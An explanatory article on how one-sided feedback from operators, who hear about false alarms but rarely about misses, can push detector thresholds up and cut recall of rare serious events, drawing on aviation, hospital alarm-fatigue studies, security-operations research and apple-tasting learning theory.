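# How feedback from operators can lower the detection of rare, serious failures

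## Alarms, thresholds and the cost of a miss

In February 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shut off nearly all of the system that warned air traffic controllers at Guam about aircraft flying too low, because the controllers were getting many false alerts. In August 1997 a Korean Air jet flew into a hill about three miles short of the airport, killing 228 people. *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, attributes the crash mainly to the crew's errors and lists the shut-off as a contributing factor.

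The Guam system was a detector, which is a system that examines a stream of cases and raises an alarm on a few of them. Heart monitors, baggage scanners, fraud checks at banks and filters for abusive posts are also detectors. Organisations adjust their detectors over time, often at the request of the operators who answer the alarms. Every false alarm interrupts these operators, but they seldom hear about an event the detector missed. Because their feedback is mostly about false alarms, it can lead to adjustments that make the detector miss more of the rare, serious events it is meant to catch.

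### The four outcomes

Each case ends in one of four ways. If there is a real event, the detector either flags it (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If there is no event, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct silence. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real events that the detector flags. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are real events. Both ratios count the same hits but divide them by different totals, so a detector can score very high on one and very low on the other.

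Operators also complain about nuisance alarms, which may be technically correct but call for no action, like a low-fuel light in a car already parked at the pump. US rules for airliner cockpits treat these alarms as a safety matter. FAA (2022) requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, and to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary ones. Reducing how often an alarm sounds is not in itself a lapse, since regulators require some reduction.

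Most alarms are based on a score, such as a heart rate or an estimated probability of fraud. The detector raises an alarm when the score is at or above a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also reduces hits, so recall falls.

### Why most alarms are false when events are rare

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the event is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), a computer-security paper, illustrates this with a medical test that is positive for 99% of people who have a disease and negative for 99% of people who don't. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. So do 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

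Axelsson's main subject was software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small site that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be genuine. At one per 1,000, precision would drop to around 2%. Recall had much less effect, since cutting it from 100% to 70% at the stricter setting lowered precision only from 66% to 58%.

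Those figures were assumed, but real conditions can be harsher. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite a measurement at one large security centre where about one in 10,000 daily alerts came from a real attack. The same arithmetic applies to driving. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that even a sensitive collision alarm with a low false alarm rate would mostly sound when no collision was coming, because collisions are so rare.

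Axelsson also calculated how often a detector is right when it raises no alarm, a result that gets less attention. Because nearly every record is harmless, the detector is almost always right in these cases, whatever its recall. Even one that caught nothing would score very well on this measure.

### When an alarm is worth raising

Low precision does not make an alarm a mistake. That depends on what the two errors cost. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *M* the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that the case is a real event. Raising the alarm does harm only if there is no event, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Silence does harm only if there is one, so its expected cost is *pM*. The alarm is worth raising when

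(1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *pM*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ *F*/(*F* + *M*).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of the threshold in which hits and correct silences can also have costs. These costs can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. The paper also points out that the best action can be the one that suits the less likely state of the world, a conclusion people tend to resist. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the detector should sound even when there is a 99.9% chance that nothing is wrong.

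The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Of all the cases to which the detector assigns 0.1%, about 1 in 1,000 must be real. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a study of financial risk detection, states this condition when it applies the rule. *From Data to Decision* (2025) applies the rule to failures in optical networks and assigns the higher cost to undetected failures. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that calibration also lets an operator calculate the new threshold directly when the costs or the base rate change, and keep the same detector.

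The formula also works in reverse, so any threshold in use implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody chose that ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on a method for judging medical tests, gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 0.8/0.2 = 4. The heart-disease study *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports consequences at thresholds from 5% to 30%. The 5% threshold implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 30% threshold implies that it is about 2.3 times as bad.

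### A detector with known numbers

Suppose a detector gives every case a score. The scores of non-events follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of events follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 3. One case in 1,000 is an event, and *M* = 1,000*F*.

The best threshold comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among events than among non-events. For these two curves, the ratio at score *x* is e^(3*x* − 4.5). *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) places the best threshold where this ratio equals the cost of a false alarm times the share of non-events, divided by the cost of a miss times the share of events. Here that is (1 × 0.999)/(1,000 × 0.001), or 0.999, because the rarity of the event and the high cost of missing it almost cancel out. The threshold is therefore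 almost exactly 1.5, halfway between the two means. A case that scores 1.5 has a probability of about 0.1% of being real, so the two versions of the rule agree.

The table shows the detector's results on a million cases, 1,000 of which are events. The first row uses the best threshold, and the other rows change one thing at a time.

| Setting | Events caught | Events missed | False alarms | Precision | Total cost, in units of *F* |
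|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1.5 | 933 | 67 | 66,700 | 1.4% | 133,500 |
| Threshold 2.0 | 841 | 159 | 22,700 | 3.6% | 181,400 |
| Better sensor (event mean 4), threshold 2.0 | 977 | 23 | 22,700 | 4.1% | 45,500 |
| Detector off | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | none | 1,000,000 |

A threshold of 1.5 gives operators more than 70 false alarms for each real one, but no other threshold does better when a miss counts as 1,000*F*. Raising it to 2.0 would remove about 44,000 false alarms and miss 92 more events, and those misses would do roughly twice as much harm as the false alarms removed. A threshold of 2.0 would be best only if a miss were about 223 times as bad as a false alarm.

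The third row has the same number of false alarms as the second, but here the improvement comes from a sensor that separates events from non-events better, and recall goes up. Operators who see only the alarms could hardly tell these two changes apart, because total alarms fall to about 23,600 in one case and 23,700 in the other, and precision differs by half a percentage point. Overall accuracy would mislead them further, since the detector is right in about 93.3% of cases at its best threshold and 99.9% when it is off. Checking cases that raised no alarm would reveal the difference, but at a threshold of 1.5, someone would have to examine around 14,000 of them to find one missed event.

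With other costs, a high threshold is clearly correct. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* includes an antibody-test scenario in which 10% of people are truly positive and a false positive has three times the cost of a miss. The target likelihood ratio is 27, which puts the cutoff far out in the tail of the negative scores. Compared with the Youden cutoff, a common default that weights the two error rates equally, this cutoff lowers the expected cost by about 63%.

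Rarity also raises the best threshold, as long as *M* stays fixed. If events in the invented example were ten times rarer, the best threshold would rise to about 2.27 and recall would drop to 77%. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) argues that *M* does not stay fixed in financial system monitoring and reliability engineering, where the effective cost of a miss grows roughly in inverse proportion to the base rate. In the example, that would raise *M* to 10,000*F* and bring the threshold back to 1.5. Inverse proportion is a modelling assumption, and presumably fits the collapse of a bank better than a stolen card. Either way, the best threshold depends heavily on *M*, the quantity people learn least about from day-to-day operation.

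### Drift towards the boundary

A threshold may not stay where the calculation puts it, because the people who guard safety usually have to keep up output, speed or comfort as well. The pressure from these other duties is known as production pressure. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives an influential account of its effects. It describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the firm fails economically, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations in how they do a job, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Management pushes for lower cost and staff look for ways to reduce effort, so these variations move the organisation away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

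Rasmussen also explained why people in hazardous systems so often fail to notice that a defence has weakened. These systems have several layers of defence, and when one weakens the others still hold, so there is no immediate visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on shortcuts that other people have taken elsewhere. He traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking made by people in different parts of the company. Each was trying to run their own part economically, and none could see the whole operation.

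A detector's threshold fits this model well. Raising it saves effort and money immediately, but the lost recall shows only when an event occurs that the other layers also miss. Rasmussen built his case largely on accidents, and accident reports come from places where drift ended badly, so they cannot show what share of organisations drifted and recovered. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a computer simulation and reproduced the drift. The forces he named are therefore enough to produce drift in a simulation, but this does not show how often they do so in real workplaces.

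He thought that wide safety margins tend to erode under pressure in unpredictable ways, and that working close to a boundary everyone can see may be safer than simply adding more caution. Similarly, a detector that raises fewer alarms may be safer. The measure that matters is end-to-end recall, the share of real events that the detector flags and a person then acts on, and people who face fewer false alarms may act on a larger share of the remaining alarms. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed in 1985 that a person working with an alarm may outperform a person working alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. In the invented example, operators would act on more events with the threshold of 2.0 than with 1.5 if having fewer alarms raised their response rate by more than about 11%.

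A fall in the number of alarms can mean that the detector got better, that its old threshold gave too much weight to avoiding misses, or that operators now have time to respond. It can also mean that the detector is missing real events. The operators' relief is much the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the change was worthwhile.

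## How people respond when most alarms are false

Removing alarms can make up for lost recall only if people respond better to the alarms that remain. The usual reason to expect this is alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or less often after many alarms that needed no action. Most of the research comes from hospitals, where monitors sound day and night, and from laboratories, where researchers can set the share of false alarms.

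### How many alarms there are

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 monitor alarms for 461 patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against a written protocol. An alarm for a stopped heart, for example, counted as true only if the patient's blood pressure fell to near zero at the same moment or the medical record showed a cardiac arrest. Of the alarms they judged, 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. Because the nurses judged only alarms that had gone off,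 the study measured precision (about 11%) but not recall.

Recent counts are similarly high. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 alarms in two months at three Swedish emergency departments. About 340,000 were technical alarms, which signal a fault such as a loose electrode. The two larger departments had 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan newborn unit, reports 565,413 alarms from sensors that measure blood oxygen and pulse. Of these, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. The study infers that many were unwarranted, though a short alarm is not necessarily false.

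Many alarms that need no action are nuisance alarms, which describe the patient's condition correctly, rather than false alarms. Christopher Bonafide's group at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed patients' rooms and classified each alarm. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), they report that 75.6% of alarms in intensive care described the child's condition correctly, but only 12.9% called for action. On an ordinary ward, the figures were 38.9% and 1.0%. About 72% of the intensive care alarms that needed no action were therefore technically correct, and a more accurate sensor would not have prevented them.

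### Matching responses to reliability

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave students a task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the participants answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either every alarm or none.

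Matching is a poor strategy for people who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and they answer a quarter at random, they act on only a quarter of the real events. By the cost rule in the previous section, they would do better to answer either every alarm or none. Matching does the most damage when alarms are rarely true. With the invented detector from the previous section, people who matched would act on about 13 real events at the threshold of 1.5 and about 30 at 2.0, even though the detector catches fewer real events at 2.0. But Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms nearly that unreliable, and people at work can often check an alarm before deciding.

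How operators respond to unreliable alarms depends on whether they can check them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews experiments in which operators who knew that a system was unreliable investigated its alarms more often and so responded more slowly. When the system gave them too little information to check, they tended to either obey every alarm or ignore them all.

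People also have to decide how far to trust a detector when it is silent. Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, distinguished compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on without checking when it doesn't). According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. Operators who get many false alarms but seldom learn of a miss could therefore stop believing the alarm and still take its silence as proof that nothing is wrong.

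### Searching for rare targets

People who inspect X-rays or luggage are also detectors, and their thresholds move too. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed that searchers miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers now call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. In a later test with baggage images, which Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, observers missed about 20% of guns and knives when half the bags held one and about 40% when 2% did, although the weapons were the same. The effect can be even stronger for very rare items. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely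 to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers needed more evidence before reporting one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Rarity did not reliably change how well they could tell targets from other items.

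The shift was larger when searchers learned after each image whether they had been right, even though this feedback included their misses as well as their false alarms. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, nearly all feedback confirms that the searcher was right to report nothing, which strengthens the habit of reporting nothing. In one driving experiment they describe, the effect appeared only when people received feedback.

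Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for screeners and radiologists, because these workers seldom learn immediately whether they judged an image correctly. They also found signs of publication bias and could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the effect occurs in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, not only in students. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate it, nor did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Becker and colleagues had more success when they added images that contained known targets. In an experiment with 102 students, participants found a larger share of ordinary targets when these images were included, and searched longer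 before deciding that nothing was there. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and was largely confined to targets resembling the added ones.

The lack of feedback may help explain why people in the intrusion-detection experiment did not become noticeably more reluctant to report a threat. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* analysed results from 51 volunteers, recruited mainly through a university, who played junior security analysts. Each alarm showed an account used in two distant cities within a short time, and the volunteers decided whether to pass it to a senior colleague. Half the alarms were false in one group and 86% in the other. Median recall was about the same, at 83% and 86%. The second group took about 40% longer, and its median precision was 33%, compared with 80% in the first.

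Most of that gap in precision comes from the base rate. The first group wrongly passed on about one in five harmless alarms. With the same error rate, the second group would have had a precision of roughly 40%, because it saw 43 harmless alarms and only 7 real ones.

The recall result is also weaker than it looks. Each person had only seven real alarms, so a single miss lowered that person's recall by 14 percentage points. Mean recall fell from 78% to 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The volunteers also had no other work and had to rule on every alarm, so the experiment left out much of what might produce alarm fatigue. The paper contrasts its result with a phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which detection worsened as malicious emails became rarer. It suggests that recall may suffer only when nearly all alarms are false, as in the 99% condition of that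 experiment.

### Response times in hospitals

Bonafide's 2015 study tested for alarm fatigue at the bedside. The researchers filmed 36 nurses over 210 hours and timed how long they took to reach a child, or look in through a window or door, when an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They included only alarm types that could signal a threat to life. For each alarm, they also counted how many alarms needing no action the same child had set off in the previous two hours.

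| Unit | Earlier alarms needing no action | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within | Modelled response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
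| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled times rise steadily in both units, but the observed times on the ward are less regular. The median response time was slightly shorter for the noisiest patients than for the quietest, but the time needed to answer three quarters of the alarms rose from about 18 minutes to almost an hour. A delay among the slowest responses is easy to miss in an average or a median.

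The study could not show that the earlier alarms caused the delay. It was too small to adjust for how ill the child was or how busy the nurse was, and one row of the table is based on only 27 alarms. The researchers counted earlier alarms from the same child, so a nurse might also have learned that this child's sensor kept slipping. That would be a reasonable inference, and it might not change how the nurse responded to other patients.

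The group's next study was large enough to adjust for several factors at once. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* describes 551 hours of video covering 38 nurses and 100 children. This time, the number of unneeded alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Nurses responded faster if they had less than a year's experience, if they had only one patient, or if no family member was at the bedside. They became a little slower with each hour of their shift. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to alarms may matter more than recent exposure, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. New nurses' faster responses fit that idea, but they could also mean that experienced nurses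 were better at recognising alarms that could wait.

There is some evidence that nurses were good at telling which alarms needed action. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms did, and that nurses answered those in about a minute on average, compared with a median of 10.4 minutes overall. Bonafide said that no delay had put a patient in danger. But the difference in response times may partly reflect how the study defined an actionable alarm. In 2015 the group counted any alarm that led staff to intervene or should have. If the later study used the same definition, a quick response could itself have made an alarm count as actionable, because staff arrived before the problem passed.

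Other observations also suggest that nurses choose which alarms to answer. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) used cameras in a Dutch newborn intensive care unit to record 5,451 alarms of the most urgent class. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms. The odds of a response were 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and rose with the length of the alarm. Nurses also came faster for unstable infants than for chronically ill ones. Half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted 10 seconds or less, so many of them ended before a nurse could have reached the room.

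Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms* covers a smaller study that followed nine nurses for 61.3 hours on a general children's unit. The nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms, most often because the context was reassuring, such as when a medical team was already in the room. The headline describes these decisions as failures, but many may have been correct.

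The Swedish emergency departments provide much more data but less detail about each alarm. Johansson and colleagues measured how long staff took to confirm an alarm on the monitor. The median was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. The median rose by 1 second for every 128 extra alarms per hour for severe alarms, and for every 4.8 extra alarms per hour for less severe ones. Technical alarms alone rose from about 100 an hour at 5 am to about 350 in the afternoon. If the relationship is linear, those 250 extra alarms would add about 2 seconds to the median for severe alarms and about 52 seconds for less severe ones. Staff apparently let less urgent alarms wait when alarms are more frequent.

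This result is reassuring about severe alarms, but the study had limits. Johansson and colleagues could not tell true alarms from false ones or measure how many alarms each nurse heard. A nurse who pressed the button to confirm an alarm may not have assessed the patient. The regression modelled the median response time, so it could have missed a delay like the one on the Philadelphia ward, where the slowest responses changed most. The study also compared busy hours with quiet ones, which can't reveal a lasting effect on people who hear alarms every day. Staff disagreed in interviews. Some thought constant alarms delayed their response to clinical alarms, and one nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf. Others thought their colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms.

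### Is it fatigue?

Researchers do not agree on what alarm fatigue is. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many gave only a loose description or no formal definition. Their own working definition includes repeated exposure to alarms, sensory overload, emotional strain and reduced response. Including reduced response in the definition creates a problem for research, because studies need to test whether alarms reduce response.

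Michels and colleagues found 16 uses of questionnaires and six of direct observation or measurement. Only two studies took place in a laboratory. Some studies linked more years in the job to greater fatigue, while others linked them to less.

A questionnaire can show that nurses feel worn down, but not that they miss real events. Likos and Tanrıkulu (2026), in *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care*, surveyed 175 intensive care nurses in Türkiye and found that alarm fatigue scores explained 4% to 7% of the variation in the reasons they gave for missed care, which were staffing, communication and material resources. This link is small and may not be real, because the same nurses gave both sets of answers at the same time, and a nurse who was unhappy with the job in general might score high on both.

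Staffing and workload are the main rival explanations for slow responses. A very sick patient sets off more alarms and also needs more care, so a nurse may be slow to reach the next alarm because of the workload rather than the earlier alarms. In *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, a 2026 interview study, nurses said that the number of patients per nurse strongly affected how fast they responded, and that they put emergency patients first when short of staff. Philadelphia nurses with a single patient responded faster, which supports this explanation. In Sweden, staffing rose and fell with the number of alarms, which may have hidden some of the effect of alarm load.

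Workload does not explain everything. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, Ali and Alharbi (2024) surveyed 216 nurses in Saudi Arabia and found that self-reported fatigue rose with the share of alarms that needed no action but did not differ with the number of patients per nurse. The survey measured how nurses feel and the Philadelphia study measured how fast they respond, so both findings could be right. The laboratory results also show that unreliable alarms can change behaviour when researchers control the rest of the task.

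These explanations call for different remedies. If unneeded alarms dull people's response to real ones, removing them should help. If nurses are overworked, they may need more colleagues. If nurses mostly ignore alarms that they correctly judge to be harmless, a slow average response is not dangerous in itself, but they may miss the occasional real emergency that looks like the earlier harmless alarms. The 2017 video study fits this last explanation best, but it included only 50 alarms that needed action. If nurses misjudged one in every 100 such alarms, a study of that size would more likely than not record no such mistake.

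## Why feedback from dismissed alarms raises the threshold

People who tire of an alarm may ignore it. They may also turn down its sensitivity, complain about it or mark it as not useful, and any of these actions can change the detector itself. This feedback is one-sided because people give it when the detector raises an alarm and rarely or never when it stays silent.

### How complaints reach the detector

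Some operators control the sensitivity themselves. Decube's software checks a company's data for faults, and users give feedback by opening an incident it has raised and clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. On some monitors, thumbs down reveals a sensitivity slider, and the new setting applies from the next scan. Under the instructions, users can click thumbs down for something the software missed as well as for a false positive, but if a fault raised no incident, there is no incident for them to open.

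In other systems, an engineer retunes the detector after operators complain. *A Modular and Adaptive System for Business Email Compromise Detection* (2023) describes software that detects fraudulent business email. Customers report both false alarms and misses. The developers give false alarms priority because a false alarm results from something the system did and because they consider high precision essential. They use reported misses mostly as ideas for new detectors. The team also examines 10 to 50 randomly chosen flagged emails each working day, which gives an unbiased estimate of precision. To estimate recall, they would need a random sample of the emails that the system let through.

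*Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) recommends collecting feedback on a new alarm strategy in hospitals through interviews, questionnaires and focus groups. Clinicians can describe the alarms that disturbed them, but not a decline in a patient's condition that both they and the monitor missed.

The revision history of SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for finding signs of an attack in computer logs, shows what happens to such changes over the years. When a rule raises alarms too often, a maintainer can add an exception, as one did for a rule that raised an alarm whenever an antivirus program upgraded itself. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined 8,234 revisions made over nine years. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. About 87% of exceptions were still in force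 after three years. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exceptions last because people review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exception stops the alarms that would have prompted a review. Adding an exception is also quick and solves an immediate problem, while removing one requires knowing why it was added. Exceptions lasted about as long on rules that were the only defence against a type of attack as on rules backed up by others, although the first group had only 71 exceptions. The study counted changes to rules, not missed attacks, and many of the exceptions may be sensible. SigmaHQ is also a shared library, so a single company's rules may develop differently.

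A manager can also set a target for false alarms. The US Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported in 2025 that the National Weather Service had met its target for false tornado warnings in 9 of 12 years, but had consistently fallen short of its targets for detection and early warning. The targets may not have been equally hard, so this doesn't show that the effort to avoid false alarms caused the shortfalls. According to Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf*, the service said in 2010 that it wanted fewer false alarms because it expected them to make the public complacent, which the article describes as conventional wisdom. The service can count the tornadoes it misses because they usually leave damage, but a manager whose detector misses a computer break-in that leaves no obvious damage may have only the false alarm figures to judge it by.

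Software can also adjust itself. *Project Hermes* (2026) is a system that asks people with wearable health sensors follow-up questions when it detects a possible problem. Users can ask for fewer questions by responding that one was not relevant or that there were too many that day, and these responses influence when the system asks again. ThirdEye Data's *Adaptive Alarm Thresholds from User Feedback with Spark Decision Trees* demonstrates a program that learns a new alarm threshold from simulated feedback, raising it from 0.950 to 0.965. The program also shows users some records below the threshold so they can point out misses. According to Ndichu and colleagues, security centres still lack a formal, auditable way to feed analysts' verdicts back into a detector without gradually suppressing real alerts.

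### What one-sided feedback does to the threshold

Under the cost rule, a detector should sound when (1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *pM*. Suppose that whoever adjusts it, a person or a program, learns of every false alarm but only a fraction *r* of the misses, and tries to minimise the harm on record. Silence then appears to cost only *rpM*, and the rule becomes

(1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *rpM*, which rearranges to *p* ≥ *F*/(*F* + *rM*).

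With *M* = 1,000*F* and complete feedback, the threshold is about 0.1%. If the adjuster learns of only 1% of misses, the threshold rises to *F*/(*F* + 10*F*), or about 9.1%. Even if the adjuster believes that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, they will act as if it were only 10 times as bad.

Operators don't report every false alarm either. If they report a fraction *s* of them, *r*/*s* replaces *r* in the formula, so the threshold depends on how likely people are to report a false alarm compared with a miss. Giving reported misses less weight, as the email developers do, has the same effect as lowering *r*.

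The table applies the formula to the invented detector from the first section, again with a million cases and 1,000 events.

| Share of misses reported | Probability threshold | Events caught | Events missed | False alarms | Precision | Total cost, in units of *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 933 | 67 | 66,700 | 1.4% | 133,500 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 768 | 232 | 11,700 | 6.2% | 243,500 |
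| 1% | 9.1% | 486 | 514 | 1,200 | 29% | 515,100 |
| None | 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | none | 1,000,000 |

When only 1% of misses are reported, recall falls from 93% to 49%. A dashboard of alarm counts and precision would show only improvement, with about 97% fewer alarms and precision 20 times as high. Adding reported misses to the dashboard would hardly help, because they would rise only from about one to about five per million cases. The recorded cost of all errors would still fall by about 90%, from 67,400*F* to 6,300*F*, while the true cost would nearly quadruple. If no misses were reported at all, feedback would raise the threshold to certainty, which this detector never reaches, so it would never sound an alarm.

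Before raising the threshold, an engineer could foresee the loss by checking the log as well as the complaints. At the original threshold, the log contains 447 true alarms that the 9.1% threshold would have suppressed. Anodot, a company that sells alerting software, describes a screen that recommends new settings and shows users the expected reduction in false positives. Showing how many past true alarms each setting would have suppressed would be just as useful. Once the threshold has gone up, events with scores between the old and new thresholds no longer raise alarms, so the log stops collecting the evidence that would justify lowering the threshold again.

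The fraction *r* also varies from case to case. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning*, which covers methods for data where only some real positives are labeled, uses disease as an example. Whether a sick person sees a doctor, and so enters the records, depends on their finances and the severity of their symptoms. Similarly, a missed event that ends in disaster will probably come to light, while a milder one may not. This should limit the drift for detectors whose misses are easy to notice.

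But even complete reporting can be slow. At the best threshold in the example, a site with 1,000 cases a year would have about 67 false alarms a year and one miss every 15 years. Most people who work there might never see a miss.

### Learning when silence brings no feedback

*Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) gives a mathematical model of one-sided feedback. A learner must taste or discard each apple in a series, and it finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. For a detector, raising an alarm corresponds to tasting, because someone then investigates, and staying silent corresponds to discarding.

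*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much the missing feedback matters. Suppose that exactly one kind of case is dangerous, out of an unlimited number of kinds, and the learner doesn't know which. With full feedback, it can stay silent until the dangerous kind appears, make one mistake and be right from then on. If feedback follows only alarms, a learner that stays silent never finds out which kind is dangerous. It has to raise some alarms to check, and its expected number of mistakes over *T* cases grows in proportion to √*T*. If every kind but one is dangerous, the learner makes at most one mistake even with feedback only on alarms, because it can raise an alarm every time until one turns out to be false.

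More generally, suppose a learner would make at most *a* false alarms and *b* misses with full feedback. Long and colleagues showed how to convert it into one that makes at most *a* + 2√(*Tb*) mistakes on average over *T* cases with one-sided feedback. If *a* is 10, *b* is 1 and there are a million cases, the limit rises from 11 mistakes to 2,010. The false-alarm term stays at 10, while the term for misses rises from 1 to 2,000. The converted learner randomly raises some alarms where it would otherwise have stayed silent, and does so less often over time.

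Researchers are still extending the theory. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2025) found that when a learner follows the advice of a set of experts and makes no random choices, its mistakes still grow at least as fast as √*T*. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner chooses which case to judge next but still gets no feedback on the cases it rejects.

These learners are designed for one-sided feedback, but a detector tuned by complaints usually is not. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) analyses a "greedy" learner that repeatedly refits its model to the cases it has accepted, as if those were all the cases. In the paper's proof, one case in ten belongs to a group that shares nothing with the others, and the group's true value lies just above the cutoff. An unlucky early sample can put the learner's estimate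 below the cutoff. The learner then accepts no more cases from that group, so it never gets the evidence to correct its estimate, and its losses keep growing.

Random checks are not always worthwhile, however. Jiang and colleagues cite Sculley's study of spam filtering, in which the simple greedy method worked better than the randomised one. The proof also depends on a group of cases that a learner can't learn anything about from the others. A learner that can generalise from one kind of event to another may recover without any random checks.

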